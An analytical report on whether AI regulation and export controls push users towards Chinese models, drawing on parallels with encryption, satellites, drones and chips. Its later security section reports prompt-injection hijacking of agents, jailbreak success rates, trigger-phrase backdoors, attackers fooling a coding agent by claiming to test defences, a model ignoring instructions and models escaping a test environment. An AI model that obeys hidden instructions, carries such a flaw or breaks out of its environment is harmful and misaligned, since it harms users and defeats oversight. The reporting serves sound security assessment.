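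Delays rarely left Europeans without a leading model. The EU lacked the top-ranked model on a widely used index only once, in 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached European users of its web app 71 days late. Even then, European developers could use it through the API from the first day. Delays also became less common. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU or the UK. GovAI suggests that US national security policy may now be a bigger obstacle to European access than European regulation.

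GovAI counted releases rather than users, so its data do not show what Europeans did while they waited. Most delays affected one company's product at a time, and Kim's and Hua's findings suggest that users facing such a delay usually choose something close to what they had. Meta's delays are the most likely to have pushed Europeans towards Chinese models, because many of Meta's models were open-weight, and Lisk found that users of open models look first to other open models. Country-level download figures could show whether Chinese models gained more in the EU than in the UK when Meta held a release back from the EU alone. The test would be imperfect, since people can easily copy a file that Meta posts in one country into another.

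Apple has attributed its delays to a different law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which tries to curb the power of the largest technology companies, partly by making them open their products to rivals. In June 2024 Apple postponed its first set of AI features in the EU, citing "regulatory uncertainties" over the DMA, DW reported. In June 2026 it announced in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that its rebuilt assistant would not come to iPhones or iPads in the EU, and gave no date for an EU release.

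Apple says the DMA would force it to give any rival assistant access to users' private data and control over their other apps. It proposed a system that would stand between rival assistants and the phone, to be phased in over 18 months, and says the European Commission refused. The Commission had already rejected the general complaint in 2025, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that nothing in the DMA "requires companies to lower their privacy standards" (Fortune, 2025). Apple still planned to offer its own assistant on Macs in the EU, so it objects to the DMA's demands on phones and tablets rather than to European AI law.

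European iPhone owners who can't get the new Siri can still install another company's chatbot, whether American, French or Chinese, though it would work less closely with the phone than Siri does. Apple's announcement doesn't include figures on what its customers use instead.

### AI use by firms in the EU and the US

Official surveys do not clearly show European businesses far behind American ones in using AI, although they should if European rules were keeping businesses away from it. The EU's overall figures come from the European Data Portal, and the national figures come from Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025), which used the same EU statistics. The American figures come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) and from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working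 paper.

| Area | Period | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 2021 | 7.7% |
| EU | 2024 | 13.5% |
| EU | 2025 | 20.0% |
| Denmark (highest in the EU) | 2025 | 42.0% |
| Romania (lowest in the EU) | 2025 | 5.2% |
| US | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
| US, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| US | December 2025 to May 2026 | 17–20% |

On the simplest comparison, the EU is level with the United States on AI adoption, or slightly ahead. But the EU survey leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, which the American one includes. Large firms use AI more, so the EU looks better than it would if both surveys covered the same sizes of firm. The US looks far ahead when its figure is weighted by employment, but that measures something closer to the share of workers whose employers use AI.

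Survey wording also affects measured adoption. The Census Bureau used to ask whether a firm used AI in producing goods or services, but in November 2025 it began asking about use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Under the old question, about 9% of American firms used AI in mid-2025. Some of the apparent doubling by the end of the year must come from the new wording, and comparing the old American figure with the EU's 20% would wrongly suggest that Europe was far ahead.

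Differences in AI use within the EU are much larger than any plausible gap between the EU and the United States. Danish firms are eight times as likely as Romanian ones to use AI, although the same EU laws apply in both countries. National regulators enforce those laws differently, but that is unlikely to explain an eightfold difference. The mix of industries and firm sizes probably explains more, since in the American data large firms and knowledge-intensive sectors use AI far more than others. These surveys do not record which country's models firms use, so even a reliable gap between the EU and the United States would not show whether firms had shifted to foreign models.

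### The AI Act and California's SB 53

The EU's AI Act is too new to have produced much evidence. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). GovAI found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed any release, but the study's data end in May 2026, before enforcement began. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, told Euronews (2026) that policymakers should take the risk of delays into account when they write AI rules.

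California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Most of them already had such plans, so the law probably cost them little.

Chinese models' share of tokens on OpenRouter jumped soon after SB 53, so a before-and-after comparison would make the law look responsible even if something else caused the jump. Comparing states would have the opposite problem, because developers sell the same models in Texas as in California. Any burden from the law would reach customers in both, so the difference between them would be close to zero even if the law had a real effect.

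Neither GovAI's study nor the adoption surveys measure a shift from domestic to foreign models under either law. The claim that the AI Act or state laws are driving users to Chinese AI is therefore a prediction. It may prove right, especially if the Commission uses its new power to restrict a leading American model, but the evidence from the GDPR gives it little support.

### Could rules increase adoption?

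Supporters of regulation often expect customers to use AI more if they trust that someone has checked it. The EU has made this argument for its own rules, and it is plausible for cautious buyers such as banks and hospitals.

The GDPR studies offer some indirect support for the idea that rules increase use by building trust. Johnson and colleagues found that use of vendors selling privacy-compliance tools more than doubled after the law, and that sites which adopted such a tool then added more vendors again. But this explained less than 2% of the recovery in vendor use. Demirer and colleagues cite research finding that the GDPR increased the average value of data to advertisers and made targeted advertising work better, perhaps because the people who still shared their data were more willing customers. These benefits to advertisers don't show that people used more digital services because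 they trusted them.

Adoption figures are also inconclusive. The share of EU firms using AI rose from 13.5% to 20% in 2025, the year the AI Act's first duties for general-purpose models began. The rise fits the argument that regulation increases adoption by building trust, but better and cheaper models would have produced the same rise, and the Commission could not yet enforce those duties.

The evidence that clear rules reassure suppliers is somewhat better. GovAI thinks European delays may have become rarer partly because regulators clarified how data protection law applies to AI, although the companies also became better at compliance and had more reason to sell everywhere. This fits Abiri's argument that good rules help companies by reducing uncertainty.

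Even if rules increase trust, domestic models may not benefit. If a rule covers all models sold in the domestic market, a Chinese developer that meets the requirements can earn the same trust as an American one. A rule that tests only American models could give them an advantage with cautious buyers, but after June 2026 a foreign buyer might also see official testing as a sign that Washington could cut off access to the model.

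## Did earlier export restrictions hand markets to foreign suppliers?

Export controls resemble the June 2026 order more closely than the GDPR does. They bind American suppliers and foreign companies that use American parts or technology, but a foreign rival that uses neither can serve the customers American companies must turn away. Since the 1980s the United States has restricted exports of strong encryption, commercial satellites, armed drones and AI chips, and foreign suppliers gained ground in all four markets. How much of that gain the controls caused is disputed in every case.

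### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. The US government treated encryption as a munition because strong encryption could stop its intelligence agencies and police from reading data. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, officials in the early 1990s generally let companies export commercial products with 40-bit keys, while people in the United States could use encryption of any strength. The 56-bit federal standard of the time had 65,536 times as many possible keys.

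A software company could make one version with strong encryption for Americans and a weaker one for everyone else, but that meant extra work. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), large vendors tended to sell the version that would pass export review at home too, so the controls also weakened the encryption available to Americans.

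Uncertainty made things worse, because officials could refuse a licence for classified reasons and applicants had no independent body to appeal to. One American company waited more than a year for permission to use its own software with its foreign offices, though its government contacts had told it approval would be a formality. Some foreign customers expected such delays and never approached American vendors.

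Foreign alternatives to American encryption products were easy to find. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than a survey had found in December 1997. At least 167 used algorithms stronger than the 56-bit standard, and the foreign products were on average comparable in quality to American ones. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group, paid for part of the research.

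But counting products doesn't show how many people bought them. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency found that American software still dominated world markets. It also found that customers, who couldn't check how strong a product was, sometimes chose a foreign one because its label promised a stronger algorithm. Both agencies helped run the controls, so they had as much reason to play down the damage as the industry had to exaggerate it.

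The best-documented loss is in online banking. Brokat, a German company, offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers, and within about four years it had half of the European internet banking market. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of Brokat's revenue. American companies lost the sale of the whole product, although the controls covered only its encryption. The government advisers who reported the case in 1998 called the difference in export rules a serious factor in commercial success, but not the only one.

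Industry forecasts were much more dramatic. In a newspaper brief reposted by DRG (1996) as *Encryption sales ban costs U.S. $60 billion*, 13 technology companies, including IBM and AT&T, predicted that the controls would cost the country up to 30% of an expected $200 billion in computer system sales. Reason's *Confronting a Crisis* described the $60 billion as a possible loss to encryption manufacturers, although the forecast covered whole computer systems. Nobody could test the forecast, because the government relaxed the rules at about the time the losses were expected.

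Lost sales also overstate the cost to the country, because workers and capital can move to other uses. A second Congressional Research Service report, *Export Controls*, estimated the annual cost of all US export controls at $500 million to $14 billion, a range too wide to support a firm conclusion.

The security argument made in 2026 was already familiar in 1999. That May, CCIA (1999), a trade association for computer and communications companies, argued that strict controls "only serve to stimulate the growth of important foreign competitors" and so undermine national security.

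The US government relaxed its controls on encryption exports in stages. From late 1996 it allowed exports of 56-bit products if the maker promised to add "key recovery", which gives a third party a spare key that the police can obtain. This damaged trust in American products, because foreign governments and security companies told customers that every one of them had a back door. In 1998 the government dropped the condition for 56-bit products. Under rules issued in January 2000, companies could export encryption of any strength to most customers after a technical review. Officials kept the power to review sales to foreign governments and armed forces, as the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) explains.

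The controls probably delayed the spread of encryption. The FBI told the National Research Council that the controls may have slowed the sale of encryption products even inside the United States. The public record doesn't show how much intelligence the delay yielded, so we can't say whether it was worth the business that went to companies like Brokat.

### Commercial satellites

In March 1999 the United States moved commercial communications satellites onto its munitions list, after reports that two American manufacturers had helped China work out why its rockets were failing. Satellite exports then fell under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which also cover components, so a European satellite with one controlled American part needed American permission before a Chinese rocket could launch it.

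The Franco-Italian company Thales Alenia Space and its predecessor responded with "ITAR-free" satellites, which they advertised as having no controlled American parts. Chinese rockets launched several of them from 2005 onwards. Buyers could therefore combine a modern Western satellite with a cheap Chinese launch, which American manufacturers could not legally offer.

American industry groups often pointed out that the US share of the satellite market had fallen from roughly three-quarters in 1995 to roughly a quarter in 2005. The comparison starts four years before the rule changed, so it includes any decline that came before the change. The telecommunications bust after 2000 also cut orders, and European manufacturers were improving anyway. In a market of 20 large satellites a year, each contract is worth five percentage points, so losing a few close decisions can look like a collapse in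 market share. The controls were clearly decisive for customers who wanted a Chinese launch, but those customers were only a fraction of the market.

The substitute was less independent of American parts than its makers had advertised. In 2013 Thales Alenia Space stopped selling satellites as ITAR-free, saying American suppliers had wrongly described some controlled parts as uncontrolled. Congress had already voted to let the president loosen the rules, and in November 2014 most commercial satellites moved back to the Commerce Department's more flexible list, though the ban on launching them from China remained.

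### Armed drones

Drones are the closest security parallel to AI models because buyers the United States turned away went to its main rival. In encryption and satellites, most alternatives came from friendly countries such as Britain, Germany and France.

American restraint on drone exports came from the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary 1987 agreement that now has 35 members. Members agree to refuse most exports of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The agreement put drones in the same category as missiles because most drones then flew one way. China never joined, and says its export drones fall just below the limit.

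*China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020; full article available in Majalla) reports that only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones before 2011, and that 18 more countries obtained them between 2011 and 2019. Eleven of the 18 bought from China, and nine of those 11 were not democracies. The United States sold only to France.

American drones were better, but Chinese drones came with fewer conditions. Takshashila Institution's *The Sky's the Limit* (2025) notes that Chinese models dominated exports without being known for the best speed or payload. A 2015 US policy required buyers to obey international law and not to use the drones for unlawful surveillance or force against their own people. The United States could cut off spare parts and ammunition to buyers who broke these rules.

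China therefore did gain in the drone market, but the effect of its arrival is a separate question from the effect of American restraint. *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022), a statistical study of armed drones from 1994 to 2019, found that a country's type of government made no significant difference to whether it obtained them until 2010. After that, non-democracies became significantly more likely to obtain them, a change the study attributes to China's arrival as a seller.

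That result is strong evidence about China's arrival but weaker evidence about American restraint. The missile agreement was in force throughout the period, so it can't by itself explain the change in 2011. It did leave the market open for China, but for more than 20 years the same restraint had lost the United States few sales to foreign rivals because hardly anyone else was selling.

The United States lost fewer customers than the 11 that bought from China. Washington would probably have refused some of the nine non-democracies under any policy because of how they might use the weapons. Others may have wanted a cheaper drone than the American one. To calculate a leakage rate, researchers would need to know which governments had asked for American drones first, and which of those would have bought them if Washington had agreed.

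The later rise of Turkey is the best argument against blaming the rule. The CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024), from a Washington think tank, covers 69 sales of armed drones by China, Turkey and the United States since 2018:

| Seller | Share of the 69 sales | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 65% | 45 |
| China | 26% | 18 |
| United States | 8% | 5 or 6 |

Turkey belongs to NATO and to the missile agreement, but its best-selling drone, the Bayraktar TB2, has a payload below the agreement's limit. The International Crisis Group's *Türkiye's Growing Drone Exports* (2024) attributes the drone's sales to its success in Ukraine, Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh and says it generally costs less or performs better than its rivals. CNAS also cites fast delivery. China restricted its exports even less than Turkey did, but it had lost first place among drone exporters by 2021.

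In July 2020 the Trump administration decided to treat slower drones, including the Predator and the Reaper, as a less sensitive category. If the old classification had been the main obstacle, American sales should have recovered, but the United States still rarely exported armed drones. The old classification may never have mattered much, or buyers may have settled on other suppliers by the time it changed. Officials also continued to review each sale, so the change may have made less difference in practice than on paper.

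Washington loosened the policy again in September 2025. Kuramitsu (2025) reports in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* that officials now review drone exports much as they review fighter jet exports, and that one official said the aim was to stop "ceding that space to Turkey and China." Saudi Arabia had asked for more than 100 American MQ-9 drones that spring, showing that demand for the American product had survived years of competition from cheaper ones.

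### AI chips

The American chip rules have a different purpose. The government wants Chinese companies to go without the best American chips, so the lost sales to China are intentional. The rules fail if Chinese companies find equally good chips elsewhere, or if the lost income damages American chipmakers more than the shortage slows China.

In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) measured what it cost American suppliers when the Commerce Department put Chinese companies on its trade blacklists. The team, from the Federal Reserve and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, compared American companies that had been selling to a blacklisted customer with other exporters to China of similar size in the same industry.

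| Effect on the American suppliers | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Share price, relative to the market, over 20 days | −2.5% |
| Market value, average supplier | −$857 million |
| Market value, all 156 suppliers | −$130 billion |
| Revenue | −8.6% |
| Number of employees | −6.6% |
| Cuts in ties with Chinese customers not on the lists | up 50–75% |
| New Chinese customers | down 60–68% |

The last two rows measure a rule's effects beyond its target. Suppliers also stopped selling to Chinese customers they could legally serve, apparently because they feared new controls or feared that those customers would pass goods on to blacklisted firms. Over the next three years, the suppliers found no replacement customers at home or in allied countries.

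The blacklisted Chinese companies adapted better, replacing lost American suppliers with Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Their existing suppliers outside the United States also earned more revenue, especially those in US-allied countries. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print chips, kept selling to China for years before the Dutch government restricted some of those exports.

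The $130 billion is what investors thought the controls would cost, not a sum of lost sales. The number of suppliers also doesn't measure the quality of the new ones. A company that replaces an excellent American part with a poor Chinese one still has the same number of suppliers. The data end in 2022 and 2023, so they mostly cover the blacklisting of individual companies, such as the network-equipment maker Huawei, and hardly cover the broad limits on AI chips that began in October 2022.

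Those broader limits have severely hurt Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. In October 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that its share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. Chinese regulators were partly responsible, because they had discouraged companies from buying the weaker chips that Nvidia could still export. Two months later, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell a stronger chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers.

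Huawei was the obvious replacement, but it couldn't make enough chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year. He had an interest in showing that the controls worked, but Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips, which suggests that Huawei's were not yet a full substitute.

For a while, the best substitute for a banned Nvidia chip was another Nvidia chip that the rules still allowed. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1, the models that made it famous, on the H800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first controls. Washington banned the H800 too in October 2023.

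### Did chip controls create the Chinese open models?

If chip controls pushed Chinese developers towards open-weight models, an earlier American restriction helped create the alternative that customers now turn to. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect on GitHub in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. They counted "forks", the copies programmers make of a software project to work on it, in the weeks around four American policy dates: the CHIPS Act of August 2022 and the chip controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

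After these events, the average language-model project gained 0.143 more forks (copies) a week from the Chinese side and 0.012 more from the American side. The Chinese increase was about 12 times the American one but still small, at one extra fork per project every seven weeks.

The study's weak point is how it tells Chinese programmers from American ones. Jin and colleagues counted a fork, or copy of a project, as Chinese if it happened in hours 0 to 17 and as American if it happened in hours 18 to 23. GitHub's public records use Coordinated Universal Time, so the "Chinese" period runs from 8 a.m. to 2 a.m. in Beijing, which is reasonable. But it also covers the whole working day in Europe and India and lasts until 1 or 2 p.m. in New York. A programmer in Boston who forked a project at 10 a.m. would count as Chinese.

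If forks came evenly around the clock from all over the world, three-quarters would fall in the Chinese period, and a worldwide surge of interest would look three times as large in China as in the United States. That is well short of 12 times, so the Chinese increase may be partly real. But forks don't come evenly, and their timing isn't enough to determine how much of the rest came from other countries, such as Germany or India.

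The study also compares language-model projects with other software, which should remove influences common to all programmers. For example, China's National Day holiday fell in the week before the October 2022 controls and would have made the baseline unusually low. The comparison can't remove a worldwide rise in interest in language models. DeepSeek released V3 less than four weeks after the December 2024 controls, which gave programmers everywhere a reason to look at Chinese AI projects. The CHIPS Act is an odd choice as well, because it mainly subsidises American chip factories. Sorting GitHub users by location, which many give in their profiles, would be a better test.

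The paper also contains a rival explanation. China's government was encouraging open-source software in its 2015 "Internet Plus" strategy, long before the chip controls, and included it in the five-year plan before the latest one. Companies such as Alibaba also had commercial reasons to give models away, since open models attract developers to their other services. The controls may have strengthened a policy that was already under way. The better evidence for that is that Chinese research shifted after 2022 towards methods that need less computing power.

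### The case for the controls

A control that loses sales can still be worth having if it slows a rival enough. Crosignani and colleagues cite two theoretical papers. In one, a dominant country may do best by restricting exports even when this destroys some value for its own firms. In the other, which models technology transfer, comprehensive limits on semiconductors could raise American welfare. Both results depend on assumptions about how much the United States gains when China falls behind, which is the point in dispute.

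Market evidence can't settle what the chip controls achieved, because it doesn't show how good Chinese models would be if their developers had been free to buy Nvidia's best chips since 2022. Strong Chinese models show that the controls did not stop China, but those models might have been stronger without the controls. Opponents answer that Huawei can spend the money from every chip order Nvidia loses on catching up, so a control that works for five years may make the following ten worse. Both effects are plausible, and the benefit to Huawei takes longer to show up.

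By the same reasoning, American restraint was less successful with drones, because it did little to keep armed drones from governments that China was willing to supply. It did keep American weapons out of conflicts where the US government did not want them, and some supporters would consider that reason enough for the policy.

### Why the four cases differ

Three conditions explain much of the difference: whether buyers had a good substitute, whether allies imposed similar limits, and how long the rule lasted.

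| Case | Was there a good substitute? | Did allies join? | How long did the rule last? | What foreign suppliers gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Yes, though buyers could rarely check its strength | Partly; other producers had controls of their own | Until 2000, with steps towards relaxation from 1996 | Niches such as online banking |
| Satellites | Yes, from Europe | No; an ally supplied the substitute | 1999 to 2014 | Market share, by a disputed amount |
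| Armed drones | Hardly any until about 2011, then China and later Turkey | Yes, but China stayed outside | From 1987, looser since 2020 | Most new buyers |
| AI chips | Only partly; Chinese chips were weaker and scarce | Some, after a delay | Broad limits since 2022 | Sales in China |

The availability of a capable foreign substitute seems to matter most. The United States lost little business because of the drone rule until a capable foreign seller appeared, and then it lost a lot. The chip rules took away most of Nvidia's sales in China without giving Chinese companies an equal product.

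Allies matter because their companies can often make the substitute. In 1998 the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, agreed to review exports of mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits. That narrowed the gap between American companies and their rivals, but each government still made its own decisions. With satellites, the United States acted alone, and European companies built a product to avoid its rules.

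A long-lasting rule gives rivals time to develop a product and find customers. Thales Alenia Space had 15 years to do this. By that standard, the June 2026 order, which lasted 19 days, was far too short to create a competitor, but no new competitor was needed because strong Chinese models were already on sale.

### How AI models differ from hardware

Foreign suppliers can replace American hardware only as fast as their factories can build substitutes. China delivered 220 drones to 16 countries over about a decade, according to a count by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI cited in the University of Pennsylvania's *Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You*. A Chinese developer can release an open-weight model and have customers in as many countries within a day. Those customers still need chips to run it, and hosted services can run out of capacity, as Moonshot's did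 when it paused new subscriptions in July 2026. But unlike drone buyers, who can't rent a factory to make more drones, these customers can rent computers from another company.

Companies can switch AI models faster than air forces can switch drones. An air force that buys a drone also needs trained crews, spare parts and ammunition, usually from the same supplier for many years. A company that moves a simple application to a Chinese model can often move it back by changing a few lines of code. A mistaken restriction on AI models might therefore lose customers faster than the drone rule did, but lifting it might also win them back more easily, at least among customers who haven't built their own products on the foreign weights.

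Encryption software is the closest technical parallel to AI model weights, because both cost almost nothing to copy. In the 1990s, officials struggled to define what counted as exporting it. The National Research Council could find no formal ruling on whether a program was exported when someone posted it on an American website or when a foreigner downloaded it. In a 1994 letter, the State Department appeared to accept posting encryption software online if its folder's name changed every few minutes and a notice reserved it for users in the United States and Canada. A rule allowing developers to publish weights only to Americans would be just as hard to enforce.

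Such a rule might also face a challenge in court. In May 1999 a federal appeals court found that the restrictions on publishing encryption source code violated constitutional free speech protections, although other courts had ruled differently. Judges might see model weights as closer to a machine than to speech because nobody reads them, whereas programmers write source code partly for other people to read.

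Closed models are more like American drones, since the supplier keeps control after the sale and can withdraw the product. But governments that bought Chinese drones had often wanted a weapon that the United States refused to sell them, or would sell only with conditions. Most companies that use Chinese models could buy American ones, and chose on price, quality or freedom to adapt. The drone case is therefore a better guide to what happens when Washington refuses a whole class of foreign customers than when it delays one model or makes it slightly more expensive.

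## What would a shift to foreign models do to national security?

An air force that buys Chinese drones needs the seller's help for years, but a company can run a Chinese AI model without ever contacting its developer. How much harm a shift to Chinese models would do therefore depends on how people use them. There are three main ways:

- through the developer's own service, such as DeepSeek's app, which runs on the developer's computers;
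- by running the weights on servers at home, as Airbnb does with Qwen;
- through a product whose seller built it on Chinese weights without saying so, as Anysphere did with Cursor's Composer 2 until an outsider noticed.

| Possible harm | Developer's own service | Weights on servers at home | Undisclosed Chinese base |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer receives users' data | Yes | No | No, if the seller runs the weights itself |
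| Political slant in the answers | Yes | Yes, unless the company retrains the model | Yes, and users don't know to look for it |
| Weak security or a hidden flaw | Yes | Yes, though the company can test for it | Yes, and customers can't easily test for it |
| The developer cuts off access or raises prices | At any time | Only for future versions | Only for future versions |
| American developers lose sales | Yes | Yes | Yes |

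The table leaves out misuse by criminals, who can download a Chinese model whether or not American companies use it.

Much of the public evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, the department that issued the June order. Commerce Secretary Lutnick used its first results on DeepSeek to argue that reliance on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted." CAISI's later results were more mixed, and some favoured the Chinese models.

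### Data

Any hosted service receives what its users type. *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, alleges that the DeepSeek app sends this data to China. It is not publicly known whether the Chinese state reads it, though Chinese law can oblige companies to hand data over. The damage would depend on what people type, since an engineer who pastes in unreleased source code gives away more than a student who wants help with an essay.

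A company that runs the weights on servers it controls removes this risk, because it decides whether the software running them can reach the internet. This is the strongest reply to the claim that Chinese models are a spying risk, and it applies to the companies whose use the House committees examined most closely.

### Hijacked agents and hidden flaws

A model hosted at home can still leak data if an attacker takes control of it. For example, an agent that reads email may obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in a message. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, found that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those based on leading US models. In a simulated workplace, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users'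 passwords.

GLM-5.2, a newer Chinese model, did much better. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on each model, then used the most effective ones in a final test with four malicious tasks, delivered through emails, calendar events and documents. None of them worked on GLM-5.2. Attacks that CAISI's own software developed eventually worked. GLM-5.2 held out against these longer than the other open models, but not as long as the closed US ones. This second test covered only one task and one delivery method. Vulnerability to hijacking therefore seems to vary by model and developer, and a company can check for it before adopting a model.

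A deliberate flaw would be harder to find. A developer could train a model to write sound code but leave a security hole when the prompt contains a particular phrase. Testers who don't know the phrase would probably miss it. The joint report of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China warns that the behaviour of Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect."

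There is little public evidence of such sabotage. CAISI's main published findings on DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM-5.2 don't include a planted flaw. This is only weak reassurance, because the GLM-5.2 assessment covers ability, hijacking and safeguards and has no test designed to find planted flaws. A developer that sabotaged a public download couldn't easily choose its victims, because everyone gets the same file, and one discovery would discredit all its models.

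Models can also do damage without anyone planning it. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports the security firm Irregular's finding that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. American models have similar problems. *Sovereign by necessity?* recounts OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that several of its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems from a test environment the company believed was isolated.

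### Political slant

CAISI also tested whether models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's misleading claims. It used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to the technology site iHLS. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with such claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for US models. The slant comes from the model's training, so it remains when a company runs its own copy of the model.

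CAISI found a wider gap between languages in Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which it tested in November 2025. The model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had added questions by then, so these figures can't be compared with DeepSeek's.

The slant matters most for people who ask a chatbot about politics in Chinese, and hardly at all for a program that summarises complaints about holiday rentals. CAISI found the slant in the models' answers but did not study whether those answers change anyone's opinions, so its influence on the public is feared but unproven.

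### Misuse

The best documented problem with Chinese models is their weak safeguards. In the 2025 tests, CAISI sent openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, which is wording meant to get around a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of them, compared with 8% for the US models.

GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious questions in CAISI's 2026 tests, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused CAISI's ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a piece of software, which did not say that the purpose was criminal. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than US models, though CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 also refused none of the offensive hacking or biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety,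 it didn't*.

Even good safeguards would not last in an open-weight model. The House committees estimate that removing them costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

The committees also point to South Korea, where an attacker broke into several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions within a few days in late September and early October 2026. According to press accounts the committees cite, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

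Attacks like this don't depend on American companies switching to Chinese models, because the weights would be online even if every American business used only American AI. A restriction on US models makes misuse worse mainly when it drives a dangerous user from an American service that can monitor them to a downloaded model that nobody monitors. Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group in September 2025 because the group was using its coding agent, which did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work in a campaign against about 30 organisations. Closed models don't stop every attack, though. The hackers got past the safeguards by telling the model that it was testing defences, and a few of the intrusions succeeded.

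### Dependence

The House committees' main warning is that American businesses will come to depend on Chinese AI, as rural phone companies came to depend on cheap Huawei equipment. A congressional committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but carriers kept buying, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove the equipment. The committees think AI models will be harder to remove because it is harder to find out which products contain them.

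The comparison between phone networks and AI models works better for cost than for spying. Both spread because they were cheap and good enough, but a downloaded model, unlike a phone network, doesn't need its maker's updates and repairs. Replacing a model can also be quick, as DoorDash expected it to be for most of its Chinese models.

China's control over future versions gives it more leverage, because some licences are already tightening and Beijing may limit foreign access. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) wrote in July that the export limits under consideration could also cover open weights. Today's low prices may not last either, since the committees say Chinese developers are running heavy losses with help from state funds and subsidised computing.

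A rise in the price of Chinese models would hurt customers less if they had an American alternative. CAISI (2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's. A customer that had to leave DeepSeek could therefore pay more, but would still have a similar model to use. GPT-5.4 mini would be less useful to a company that needs to adapt the weights itself, because the model is closed.

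Closed American services also create dependence, as foreign customers found in June 2026, and *Sovereign by necessity?* recommends open-weight models as one of several hedges. A French hospital may be safer in this respect if it runs a Chinese model on its own servers. The United States would still lose influence if the hospital switched, so a shift can harm American security without harming the country where it happens.

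### Lost sales and copied models

Lost sales matter to security because sales pay for the next generation of American models. China also wants the influence that comes with supplying other countries. According to the House committees, its cabinet has called for an open-source AI system with "international influence". Researchers at a state academy have described a strategy of cheap exports that bind users to Chinese technology. These documents are good evidence of the aim, but they don't show how much influence China would gain.

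A joint advisory from the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA on 8 September 2026 described a different harm to American developers, accusing six Chinese companies of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from leading US models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, the advisory described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

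The advisory's accusation concerns how the companies built the Chinese models, although people sometimes cite it as evidence that the models are dangerous to use. The accusation also complicates the case against restrictions. If Chinese developers learn by questioning American models, they can't learn from one that the US government keeps off the market, so withholding it could weaken the Chinese models that customers might switch to. The size of this effect depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying, which can't be determined from a count of tokens.

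### Weighing a rule's benefit against its leakage

The leakage rate mostly reflects ordinary customers, while a rule's benefit depends on a few dangerous users. Hackers could download a Chinese model that serves them just as well even if every ordinary customer stays with American models, or they could find nothing as good even if most customers leave.

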